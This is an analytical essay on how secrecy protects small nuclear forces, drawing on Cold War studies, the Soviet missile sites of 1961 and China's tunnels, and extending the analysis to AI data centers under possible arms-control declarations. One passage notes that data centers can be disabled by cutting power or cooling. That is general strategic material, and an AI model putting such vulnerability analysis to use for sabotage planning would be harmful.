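# Concealment as protection for small nuclear arsenals and AI data centers

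## How hiding protects a small force, and what a disclosure can reveal

A state can protect its weapons and installations by hardening them, building many of them, or hiding them. States with small nuclear arsenals have relied heavily on secrecy. They move missiles by road, dig tunnels and keep locations secret. States that build large data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) now face a related choice. Some strategists have proposed that rival powers restrain each other by threatening to sabotage these sites, and an agreement to limit AI would probably require its members to declare what they own. It is an open question whether such a declaration would make the weaker party easier to attack. The terms for analyzing this question come from the nuclear strategy of the late 1950s.

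### First strike, second strike and counterforce

A *first strike* is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. A *second strike* is retaliation with whatever survives. *Counterforce* is the targeting of weapons rather than cities or the economy. *Survivability* is the chance that a force or facility still works after an enemy tries to destroy it.

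Deterrence depends on being able to strike back after an attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued against the common belief that a few bombs are enough to keep the peace. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter supposed that the ten bombers were at ten separate points, in shelters so strong that only a hit within the bomb crater would destroy them. He still gave each bomber about one chance in a million of surviving an attack on that scale. His estimate assumes that the attacker knows the ten points. An attacker who did not know them would have to spread the same missiles over every place a bomber might be.

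Survival is also only one of the six requirements on Wohlstetter's list. A retaliatory force has to be affordable and safe in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses and destroy a target that may have shelters of its own. A missile that survives the attack may therefore still fail to destroy its target.

### What each kind of protection costs an attacker

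The simplest protection is a larger force, and the protection grows faster than the force does. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagined a defender who needs about 100 missiles to survive an attack and an attacker whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one. To leave the defender with too few, the attacker has to fire a little over 200 missiles at a force of 200, more than 800 at a force of 400, and more than 2,400 at a force of 800. Each doubling of the force raises the number of shots needed per target.

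The advantage disappears if the owner puts many warheads on one missile. Hobson (1991), in *The ICBM Basing Question*, measured protection by the "price to attack", the number of warheads an attacker uses for each warhead destroyed. For a single-warhead missile in an ordinary silo (a reinforced underground shaft), the figure was about 2. For the American MX, which carried ten warheads, it was 0.2, meaning the attacker destroyed five warheads for each one used.

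Hardening means strengthening or burying a target so that it survives a nearby explosion, which forces the attacker to use more accurate or more powerful weapons. In the standard model that Hobson used, a weapon destroys the target if it lands within a radius R, and its accuracy is measured by its CEP, the distance from the target within which half of all shots fall. The target's chance of surviving one exploding warhead is 0.5 raised to the power (R/CEP)². This chance is 50% if R equals the CEP, and drops to about 6% if the attacker then halves the CEP. Hardening can therefore lose its value within one generation of guidance systems. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that one American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance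 three decades later.

Dispersal forces the attacker to use at least one weapon per site. The sites only need to be far enough apart that one explosion can't destroy two of them, and putting oceans between them adds little protection. Wohlstetter thought some dispersal was essential but doubted that it could protect a force by itself. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile able to destroy it cost perhaps sixteen million. Even allowing for missiles that fail or miss, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

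A *mobile launcher* is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile, so the missile need not stay at a known place. An attacker has to track it continuously or bombard the whole area where it might be. Hobson calculated that bombardment would take 40 attacking warheads for each one destroyed if the target were 500 warheads on trains moving unpredictably over 160,000 kilometers of railroad. If the same trains were parked at seven known bases and the attack came without long warning, it would take only 0.04 attacking warheads for each one destroyed. Being able to move protects the trains only if it leaves the attacker uncertain where they are.

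Mobility and hardening can also partly substitute for each other. A half-megaton explosion would wreck an unarmored Soviet SS-25 launcher up to about 7 kilometers away, but the armored launcher planned for the American Midgetman missile only within 1.6 kilometers. To force an attacker to use 1,100 warheads, the Soviet launchers would have needed 190,000 square kilometers to roam in, while the American ones would have needed 10,000.

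Decoys make an attacker shoot at empty targets. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, describes an Air Force plan to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters. Each missile would have 23 shelters and 22 dummies, and a large truck would shuffle them among the shelters. An attacker would need at least 4,600 warheads, or as few as 200 if it could tell the real missiles from the dummies.

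The plan's size and cost also depended on the size of the Soviet arsenal. OTA calculated that if the Soviet Union could aim 7,000 warheads at the system by 1990, the plan would need about 8,250 shelters and 360 missiles for 100 missiles to survive. The estimated cost would rise from $43.5 billion to $62.4 billion in 1980 dollars.

Active defense, meaning interceptors that shoot down incoming weapons, further increases the number of warheads an attacker needs. OTA examined a short-range system that would probably stop the first warhead aimed at each missile. Since the attacker would not know which shelters were defended, it would have to send two warheads to every shelter, which has the same effect as doubling the number of shelters. This works only if both the missile and the interceptor unit are hidden.

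Secrecy is thus one way to protect a small force, and most of the other ways depend on it. If an attacker could find and hit individual trains, Hobson's price of attacking the random rail force would fall from 40 to around 0.1. For single-warhead missiles hidden among many silos, losing concealment lowers the price from 11 to about 2, the same as for any ordinary silo. The price falls less for the silos because they are still hardened and separate once the secret is out, while the trains have no other protection.

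No single figure describes how exposed a force is. Leitenberg (2026) argues from the attacker's side that one cannot simply assert that a counterforce capability does or does not exist, because it depends on interactions among the target's hardening and dispersal and the attacker's accuracy, yields and tactics.

### Twenty missiles and four hundred

The *trailing power* in a rivalry is the state with fewer weapons or, in the AI case, with less computing power and weaker AI. It has a particular reason to care about concealment, which a simple probability calculation shows.

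Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying any given missile. A state with 20 missiles would have one left on average (20 × 0.05), and a state with 400 would have 20. The difference is much larger in the chance of losing every missile, which is about 36% (0.95²⁰) for the smaller force and about one in a billion (0.95⁴⁰⁰) for the larger one.

How serious a 36% risk is depends on what one thinks deters an attacker. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, places some theorists at the optimistic end of the debate. They hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because an attacker would focus on the 64% chance that at least one missile survives and a city may be lost. Wohlstetter's list of obstacles weakens that argument, since a lone surviving missile may receive no order or may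 fail to get through. The arithmetic cannot settle how much risk an attacker would run, but it does show that in this range modest changes in the attacker's skill greatly affect the small force's chance of survival.

If better hiding cuts the attacker's chance of destroying each of the small state's missiles from 95% to 80%, the expected number of survivors rises from one to four, and the chance of losing them all falls from 36% to about 1%. Without better hiding, the state would have to build 60 more missiles to expect four survivors. The large force also benefits from the same improvement, but it isn't decisive there because the chance of total loss was already negligible.

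The other methods are harder for a trailing power to afford. If it builds more missiles and shelters, a richer rival can add warheads, and more accurate missiles make hardening less effective. Lieber and Press expected better accuracy and sensors to widen the gap between strong and weak nuclear states, and they warned that concealment itself was becoming less reliable. Wohlstetter had noted that a closed political system can keep the size and position of its forces secret much better than a democracy can, an advantage that does not depend on wealth.

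### When one discovery exposes many missiles

The calculation assumes *independence*, meaning that finding one missile does not change the chance of finding the next. This is often untrue in practice, because launchers may share a radio code, a camouflage pattern, a maintenance depot or a movement schedule that a clerk might sell.

In the extreme case, a single secret protects the whole force, and the attacker has a 95% chance of learning it. The expected number of surviving missiles is still 1 for the small force and 20 for the large one, but now either every missile survives or none does. Both states have a 95% chance of losing everything, so the large force's size no longer protects it against total loss. In intermediate cases, the chance of total loss depends on the number of separate secrets, not the number of missiles. If 400 missiles are divided into 20 groups, each protected by its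 own secret, the chance of total loss is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, the same as for 20 separately hidden missiles.

OTA found the MX plan exposed to this kind of failure. A missile and its dummy had to match in weight, heat, magnetism, radiation, sound and chemical traces, and in how far the ground tilted under the loaded truck, which was a matter of thousandths of an inch. OTA wrote that engineers might neutralize dozens of these signatures and still miss one that could imperil the entire force. The owner might never find out, because a breach would probably give no sign. If an attacker discovered only a few missiles, the rest would not be significantly threatened. A leak between these extremes could come from a hidden sensor halfway along a cluster's road. If the sensor could distinguish a real missile in transit, the attacker would learn which half of the shelters to ignore.

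A disclosure can give away one site, or it can supply a pattern, such as a standard layout or a typical power line, that helps an attacker recognize all the others. The second risk is easy to miss when judging each disclosed item separately.

### The facts a declaration may contain

A *declaration* is a state's formal statement of what it holds, made under an agreement. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* gives warhead numbers, types and storage locations as examples, and proposes that states commit to such data in coded form before publishing it. These facts, and others that inspectors might want, differ widely in their value to an attacker.

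Disclosing only that a program or facility exists lets a rival know there is something to look for, unless the rival already knew.

A total number doesn't tell an attacker where to aim, but it does help the attacker judge whether its search is complete. An attacker that has located 19 launchers may be encouraged to strike if it learns that there are 20, because it has only one left to find, and discouraged if it learns that there are 60.

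A *site* is a base, a tunnel complex or a plot of land. Knowing its location usually gives an attacker most of what they need to hit anything that cannot move. If the site houses mobile missiles, the attacker learns where to start looking, and possibly where to strike before the vehicles leave.

A mobile launcher's exact position at a given moment is the most dangerous fact about it, and also the one that becomes outdated fastest. Hobson assumed a speed of 45 kilometers an hour. At that speed, a soft Soviet launcher needed about ten minutes to drive out of reach of a half-megaton explosion, and an armored American one needed about two. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so a position reported before launch would let an attacker destroy the vehicle only if it stayed nearby, for example because it had stopped for the night.

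*Internal layout*, meaning where the doors, control rooms or generators are, matters little to someone planning a nuclear explosion overhead, but much more to a saboteur or a pilot with a few conventional bombs. *Current activity* includes whether missiles have left their garages, whether crews are on alert and what work is under way. Knowing this helps an attacker choose when to strike, a freedom Wohlstetter counted among the attacker's great advantages.

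Inspection can reveal several of these facts at once, even if no one intends it. Jane Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a state that promises to keep a weapon away from its military bases. To let others check this, the state has to reveal where the bases are, which makes them possible targets in a later war. Coe and Vaynman treat this problem as the main reason arms control is rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arming to assure others that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security.

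### Marginal exposure

American officials had the same worry before any such agreement existed. In October 1958, as Washington prepared for talks with Moscow on preventing surprise attack, a secret US paper by McRae, Lowry and Samson, in *Stability*, warned that "without appropriate unilateral actions", inspection might improve target information so much that too little striking power would remain after an attack. An owner who knows what inspectors have seen can move it, harden it or build more.

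The useful measure is *marginal exposure*, which is how much a disclosure raises an attacker's chance of success beyond what its own intelligence already gives. Suppose a rival's satellites and spies give it an 80% chance of destroying each of the 20 missiles, and a declaration raises this to 95%. Expected survivors fall from four to one, and the chance of losing all 20 rises from about 1% to 36%. If the rival already had a 95% chance, the same declaration changes nothing. If the owner moves the missiles after the inspectors leave, the rival's chance against each one may return to 80% or lower. The harm depends as much on the rival's prior knowledge and the owner's response as on what the document contains.

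A government can't easily measure how much a disclosure would add to a rival's knowledge, because what the rival already knows is secret. When deciding what to declare, the government has to guess, and it may overestimate or underestimate what the rival knows. Historical cases help because later evidence sometimes shows what each side knew at the time.

Secrecy does not always hurt the rival. If neither side can find the other's missiles, neither gains much by shooting first. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, suggested that two enemies might both welcome some kinds of secrecy as protection against surprise attack, and might even agree to forgo surveillance that would reveal mobile missiles on railroads.

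### AI data centers and compute

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers. One built for AI contains thousands of specialized chips, originally developed for computer graphics, that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The usual reference chip is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. Technicians mount the chips in servers, stack the servers in racks, and connect the racks with fast cables so that the chips can work together on one problem.

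An H100 chip draws up to about 700 watts. With servers, networking and cooling included, 10,000 of them draw roughly 10 megawatts, about as much as several thousand American homes. The power comes through a substation and transformers or from generators on the site. Nearly all of it turns into heat, which pumps, chillers and fans have to carry outdoors. The chips stop at once if they lose power and have to shut down soon afterward if they lose cooling, so an attacker can disable a data center by cutting off either one.

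AI data centers mainly train models and run them. During training, which takes weeks or months, chips process vast amounts of text, images or other data and gradually adjust the billions of numbers that make up the model. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Training a large model works best on many closely connected chips, while inference is easily divided among distant sites. A model is a file, so if the building is destroyed, an owner with a copy elsewhere loses computing power and time but not the model.

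*Compute* is computing power, measured in chips, operations per second or total operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Because chips differ, analysts often convert them into *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the compute of one H100.

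Governments and researchers count compute because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Ideas and software are much harder to count. Compute is an imperfect measure because a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same chips.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds plausible similarities between verifying nuclear treaties and verifying AI treaties, including the need to protect sensitive information and to check nationwide inventories of items with both civilian and military uses. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the comparison is useful for methods but questionable for strategy, because some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and a race that one side might win for good may not offer that basis.

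Data centers also differ from mobile missiles as targets because they don't move. The owner of a mobile launcher can disclose its base while hiding its current position. An attacker who learns a data center's address knows its position for as long as the building stands.

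## The Soviet Union's secret military sites, 1946 to 1961

Like data centers, the first Soviet intercontinental missiles stood on large, unprotected sites and could not be moved. Their main protection was that American planners did not know where the sites were. In 1946 and 1955 the United States proposed inspections that would have opened Soviet territory to outsiders, and the Soviet Union refused both times. By September 1961 American satellites had found several of the missile sites, and a White House adviser was working out how many bombers it would take to destroy them.

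### The inspection offers of 1946 and 1955

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining. Its staff would survey uranium and thorium deposits in every country and search for secret plants. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the control system was working.

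The Soviet Union had no bomb yet, but inspectors would have found the mines, laboratories and unfinished plants of its secret weapons program. While looking for hidden plants, they would also have seen a good deal of Soviet heavy industry, including its railroads and power supplies. The order of the steps made this worse for Moscow, because the United States would have learned where the targets were before giving up its bombs.

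The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded within days by proposing the opposite sequence, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Soviet officials refused to give up the veto and argued that an authority with such powers would violate state sovereignty and interfere in the Soviet economy. In 1947 they offered periodic inspection of declared mines and plants. This would have exposed less territory, but American officials thought it was too weak to catch a cheater.

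At the Geneva summit in July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The proposal soon became known as Open Skies. Each country could have used the flights to check what the other had declared in its blueprints. Both would have had the same rights, but the United States stood to learn much more, because Soviet officers could already learn a lot about American bases from maps, newspapers and travel, while much of the Soviet Union was closed to foreigners.

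Khrushchev told Eisenhower the same day that the plan was a scheme for espionage. In August, Premier Nikolai Bulganin told the Supreme Soviet that aerial photography would achieve little, since both countries were large enough to hide whatever they liked. These objections are hard to reconcile, because photographs that missed the important things would also have been of little use to spies.

Sovereignty and espionage were thus the main public reasons. Historians mostly infer the fear of targeting from the American bombers within range and the great care Moscow took to hide its bases. Decades later, Khrushchev's son Sergei also recalled that his father thought the Americans were looking for targets and might attack sooner if they saw how weak Soviet air defenses were. This is a family recollection, and a closed political system had other reasons to keep foreigners out. But his account identifies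 two separate secrets, the positions of the forces and their weakness.

### What planners could not see

In the early 1950s, American target lists for the Soviet interior relied on old maps, wartime German air force photographs, and interviews with returning prisoners. These sources could locate a city or an old steelworks, but they were little help in finding an airfield built in 1952 and no help in finding the missile sites built later.

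The U-2, a reconnaissance plane that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters, first crossed the Soviet Union in July 1956. It photographed bomber bases and, in 1957, the missile test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. But it flew only about two dozen missions over Soviet territory in four years, each covering a strip of ground, and the flights ended when a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 in May 1960. That August the first successful Corona satellite dropped a capsule of film that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Corona's early pictures showed little about a weapon, but analysts could use them to find and count launch sites.

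Until then, analysts had to infer the size of the missile force from Soviet tests, factories and boasts. A CIA history (1975) traces the "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), to an "information gap" that closed only in late 1961. The CIA's historians credit spies and intercepted communications, as well as photographs, with closing it.

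The estimates for mid-1961 fell as the evidence improved. The 1960 figures below come from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the June figure comes from Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network. The September figures come from a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by the American intelligence agencies, printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

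| Date of estimate | Whose estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready around mid-1961 |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 |
| June 1961 | National Intelligence Estimate, main figure | 50–100 |
| September 21, 1961 | All agencies except the Air Force | 10–25 |
| September 21, 1961 | Air Force dissent | about 50 |

The Air Force had access to the same evidence as the other intelligence agencies. Its intelligence chief argued that the Soviets had had a reliable missile for more than 18 months and must have deployed it in large numbers. The other agencies thought the missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely and that Moscow was waiting for a smaller one.

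The full text of the estimate, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), reports that analysts had confirmed three ICBM complexes under construction and suspected two more. They had earlier suspected three of the five locations, but the other two were a surprise, and many places that had looked suspicious turned out to hold no missiles. Analysts recognized field sites partly because the launch pads closely resembled those at the test range. This shared design made concealment harder, because pictures of one well-known installation helped expose others hundreds of miles away.

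The complexes were also easy to destroy. At Yur'ya, northeast of Moscow, analysts counted eight unhardened launchers in four pairs, with the pairs only three or four nautical miles apart. The site had a rail spur and took about two years to build, so satellites had many chances to detect it before the missiles arrived.

Analysts were also surprised to find that most or all Soviet medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States, used fixed sites. They had believed that these missiles were in mobile units, and the support equipment was in fact carried on trucks. The sites were in woods, which hid them from people on the ground but not from a camera overhead. Analysts had firmly identified about 50 such sites, with some 200 launch pads, between the Baltic and southern Ukraine.

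### A first strike with 55 bombers

The new estimate arrived during the Berlin crisis. In June 1961 Khrushchev had demanded a settlement by December that would change West Berlin's status, and in August the East German government began building the Berlin Wall. If Soviet forces defeated a Western column on the road to Berlin, the next step in the American plans was general nuclear war under the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP-62). The Joint Chiefs of Staff expected the full attack to kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, according to a document described in Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). The attack would also have struck China and Eastern Europe.

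Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, worked with Harry Rowen of the Defense Department to sketch a smaller alternative to SIOP-62, a surprise attack on only those Soviet forces that could reach the United States. Kaysen (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, counted 88 aim points, compared with 1,077 in SIOP-62. The 88 included 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases where bombers would stop on the way to America, and 16 points at ICBM sites. The 16 points allowed two for each of "at most" eight sites, but American forces could target only four of those sites at the time.

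Smith (1961), an Air Force major who summarized the study under the same title, wrote that the staging bases could wait for a second wave, which left 62 aim points. Of these, 21 lay so close to another target that a single bomber could hit both, so 41 bombers would be enough. To allow for losing a quarter on the way, the plan would have to send 55 into Soviet airspace. They would spread out, fly in low to avoid radar and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes. Kaysen ruled out missiles because the United States had few and could not count on their reliability or accuracy.

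He expected the first raid to kill fewer than a million people in the Soviet Union, and probably not much more than 500,000. The United States would hold back most of its weapons and threaten to use them on Soviet cities if Moscow retaliated.

Kaysen wrote that the attack would need "up-to-date, complete information about the target system", which he did not claim to have. There might be more missile sites than he had counted. In a crisis, the bombers might scatter to other airfields or already be in the air with bombs, and missile submarines might be at sea. He called his allowance for losses "quite arbitrary", and it assumed that Soviet defenses would shoot down no aircraft.

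The ICBM sites had been the most secret Soviet targets, but they were a smaller part of an attacker's problem than the bombers, which carried about three-quarters of the explosive power in Kaysen's illustrative table of the Soviet force. The bomber bases were known and could not be hidden for long, but the aircraft could leave. Knowing where a base was therefore helped only an attacker who also knew whether the bombers were there.

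Soviet missiles posed a similar problem of timing. When Kennedy asked how quickly they could fire, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Lyman Lemnitzer, reported that crews on alert with fueled missiles needed 5 to 10 minutes. Crews on routine standby with cold equipment could need up to three hours (Burr 2001, *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*). A raid might catch cold missiles on the ground, but it would probably fail against missiles on alert. Because satellites dropped their film by parachute, a president could not learn from them whether the missiles were on alert that morning.

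### Why the plan stayed on paper

General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative, gave the president a summary of the proposal on September 19. The same day, Taylor passed on the president's questions for General Thomas Power, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*. Kennedy asked, among other things, whether the target list would grow too long for surprise to be possible if the first wave also had to hit the medium-range missiles facing Europe. The September estimate credited the Soviet Union with 250 to 300 of these launchers, many more than its ICBMs, so a strike that protected New York could leave London and Bonn exposed.

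Power met Kennedy the next day and disputed the good news about ICBMs. The notes of the meeting are in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*. Power said the United States had usable photographs of only 10% of the Soviet Union and had found 20 ICBM pads in that area, so the rest might contain many times more. He wanted to resume U-2 flights. Lemnitzer and Taylor rejected both his figure and his inference.

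The disagreement was partly about which area to count. If launch pads were spread evenly over the whole country, 20 in a tenth of it would imply 200 in all. The National Intelligence Estimate, finished the following day, reported good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. On that basis, 20 pads would imply fewer than 40 in all. An honest Soviet declaration of the total would have settled the argument and told American planners how close their target list was to complete.

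Even a complete list of targets would have left a large risk of retaliation. SIOP-62 planners expected an average 87% chance that at least one weapon would go off at each aim point, even though they assigned several kinds of weapon to the same target. At that rate, Kaysen's smaller raid would have missed about 11 of its 88 aim points. Even with a 99% chance at each point, the chance of hitting all 88 would have been only about 41% (0.99⁸⁸). Kaysen estimated that a few megatons on American cities could kill between 5 and 13 million people, and his table listed two one-megaton bombs for a single Soviet medium bomber.

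Kaysen and Rowen did not recommend carrying out the attack. In an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Kaysen called the work "a back of the envelope calculation". He said they had wanted to see what such a plan would look like, partly because a government whose only plan is an enormous attack may end up using it. The interviewer told him that two White House colleagues, Theodore Sorensen and Marcus Raskin, had criticized the idea. Kaysen conceded some merit in the argument that making a plan is the first step toward using it.

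Lemnitzer effectively ended the matter in October by defending SIOP-62 and arguing that American forces were themselves too vulnerable to allow a more flexible plan. Burr reads this as a tacit rejection, but adds that Lemnitzer did not object to striking first as such, since the existing plan already included a pre-emptive option. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a July 1961 briefing to Kennedy on pre-emptive plans, and reported that some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently expected that the United States would have enough missile superiority for a successful first strike by late 1963.

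Defense Secretary Robert McNamara doubted that such superiority could last. In a draft for Kennedy dated September 23, he called a full first-strike capability "almost certainly infeasible", because the Soviet Union could defeat it fairly cheaply with submarines at sea and missiles in hardened, dispersed silos. But he was describing the mid-1960s, and in September 1961 the Soviet ICBM force was neither hardened nor well dispersed. The immediate danger passed for political reasons. On October 17 Khrushchev dropped his Berlin deadline, and he and Kennedy were already exchanging private letters to seek an agreement.

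### Telling Moscow what Washington knew

Four days later Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, gave a speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. Kennedy had read and approved the text. Time's *Our Real Strength* excerpts the speech at length, including its central comparison that after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could still strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. Gilpatric gave no count of Soviet missiles and did not mention satellites. But he said that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Washington had to believe Soviet boasts, so Moscow could tell that the bluff had failed.

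In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Gilpatric gave two reasons for the speech. The administration wanted to convince Moscow that it would meet any threat to Berlin, and to persuade its NATO allies to strengthen their conventional forces. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, American officials also showed the allies pictures, in briefings that the KGB was almost certain to hear about. The Soviet defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, replied two days after the speech that the threat did not frighten his country.

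Soviet radar operators had tracked the U-2, and Moscow knew that American satellites were passing overhead, but it could not know how much analysts had learned from the film. The speech gave up part of that advantage by revealing what they had learned. Moscow could now move, harden or multiply its missiles, but Khrushchev chose the faster remedy of putting medium-range missiles in Cuba. Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis* connects that decision, made in the spring of 1962, with American boasts of superiority and hints that Washington might use nuclear weapons first. The missiles in Cuba would threaten much of the United States without a ten-year wait for ICBMs that he could hardly afford.

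### How much secrecy had protected

Keeping the locations of its military sites secret protected the Soviet Union while the secrecy lasted. Kaysen could not have written his study in 1958, because he would have had no missile sites to list. In 1955, when American planners knew far less about Soviet bases, an attacker would have learned a great deal from the blueprints and flights of Open Skies. By late 1961 the same disclosure would have added less, but it would still have revealed the complexes that satellites had missed and confirmed that there were no others.

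The value of secrecy about the size of the force is harder to judge. The Soviet bluff discouraged an attack for a few years. While American officials believed the Soviet Union had 100 or 200 ICBMs, a first strike looked hopeless, because most of the missiles would have been at unknown locations. But the same belief helped to justify a larger American arsenal, which would make a later attack more dangerous. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and Kaysen recalled that this affected the later decision to buy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, about twice as many as he and the president's science adviser thought necessary. Pressure from the Air Force, which wanted thousands more, also influenced the decision.

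The Soviet Union had refused inspection, but it could not control when its secrecy would end. It had relied on concealment for sites that took two years to build, followed a standard layout and could not withstand a nearby explosion. Once satellites had photographed a site, little else protected it. Soviet engineers later put missiles in hardened silos and eventually on mobile launchers. Negotiators then had to find ways to count the mobile launchers without revealing where each one was.

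## China's tunnels and mobile missiles

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964 and promised then never to use nuclear weapons first. If China keeps this promise, it will fire its nuclear missiles only after a nuclear attack, so they deter an enemy only if some are likely to survive one. For decades China had far fewer missiles than the Soviet Union or the United States. It kept their number and positions secret, put some on trucks, and dug a network of tunnels to hide them. More recently it has built fields of missile silos, which outside researchers soon found in commercial satellite images.

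### How much uncertainty deters an attacker

In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, and Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear strike. China had a few bombers and some medium-range missiles. The Beijing scholar Wu Riqiang writes in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013) that neither government thought China could retaliate with them. Premier Zhou Enlai said that China would resist "to the end" but did not mention nuclear retaliation. A Soviet marshal privately said that even a limited strike would lead to endless guerrilla warfare.

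By 1974 American intelligence credited China with "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability" against the Soviet Union. The main change was the DF-3 missile, which China had begun to deploy in 1971. Trucks could move it, and it needed no fixed support facilities because it used storable fuel. Its crews at first took at least four hours to prepare a launch, and very few missile regiments could launch without help from outside technicians. Foreign analysts could rarely learn of these weaknesses and, in Wu's view, probably assumed that any deployed missile worked. Secrecy about readiness therefore made the force look stronger than its commanders believed it was.

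Wu argues that China has relied on "first strike uncertainty", meaning that an attacker cannot be confident of destroying every missile. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) describes a more demanding strategy, in which enough weapons survive a first strike to inflict unacceptable damage. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Cunningham and Fravel describe China's goal and agree that its leaders historically lacked confidence in achieving it. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) models nuclear attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. Retaliation was far from assured in any of them. Wu infers that China needs very little certainty of retaliation to feel safe. The absence of an attack in those years is weaker evidence that so little certainty deters attackers, because perhaps no country wanted to attack.

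China had very few missiles that could reach the United States. In the mid-1990s, its only missiles with that range were about 20 liquid-fueled DF-5s in silos. By 2015, according to figures that Cunningham and Fravel cite, roughly 40 missiles could reach the continental United States and another 20 could reach Alaska or Hawaii. Together they could carry about 83 warheads.

China had so few missiles that the total was worth hiding. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, explains that China deliberately left the number of its fixed missiles uncertain, so an American planner who had located 20 silos could not rule out a twenty-first. But Li, an arms control expert at Tsinghua University, thought better American intelligence was steadily weakening this protection. China also could not tell how accurate the American count was, so it could not estimate how many of its own missiles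 would survive an attack.

The Soviet Union and the United States eventually exchanged the coordinates of their silos. Wu reports that, from the Chinese perspective, doing the same would undermine deterrence. The number of silos helps explain this view, because an attacker who knows every location would still need hundreds of warheads against a state with hundreds of silos, but far fewer against a state with 20.

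### The Underground Great Wall

Chinese media call the tunnel network the Underground Great Wall. In the Belfer Center's *China's Underground Great Wall*, the nuclear policy researcher Hui Zhang describes about 3,000 miles of tunnels, some of them hundreds of meters below mountains. Trucks and trains can carry missiles, crews and equipment between parts of the network. Crews can also prepare missiles for launch while still underground, where satellites can't see them. This was a large improvement for older liquid-fueled missiles, which could need two hours of preparation, sometimes on an open launch pad.

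Zhang reports that military engineers began work on the tunnels in 1985 and finished about ten years later. The Diplomat (2011) places the tunnels in Hebei province, in northern China, and gives 1995 as the starting date. It adds that a Chinese military publication confirmed their existence in December 2009.

The announcement started a dispute about what the tunnels contained. Phillip Karber of Georgetown University suggested that a network that large might hold about 3,000 nuclear weapons, more than ten times the usual estimate. Zhang replied that the tunnels were missile bases as well as storerooms, and that their length was a poor guide to the number of weapons. He compared them to the ocean, which protects a missile submarine because most of it is empty.

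Wu checked the claim against China's supply of bomb material. Outside experts estimated that China had 1.8 tons of weapon-grade plutonium and 16 tons of highly enriched uranium. If a warhead uses 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 of uranium, the plutonium would be enough for 450 warheads and the uranium for 640. Wu assumed that China kept half its material in reserve, which left roughly 200 to 300 warheads. These inputs are estimates too, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor to allow for 3,000 warheads.

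Zhang thinks Beijing revealed the tunnels so that rivals would believe in its ability to retaliate. The disclosure gave an attacker reason to think that destroying every visible missile might not be enough, but it did not list the tunnel entrances and offered little help in finding the other missiles. China still kept its total number of warheads secret, which left room for guesses like Karber's. A rival that believes such a guess may build more weapons in response, as the United States did when it overestimated the Soviet missile force.

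### From storage to launch

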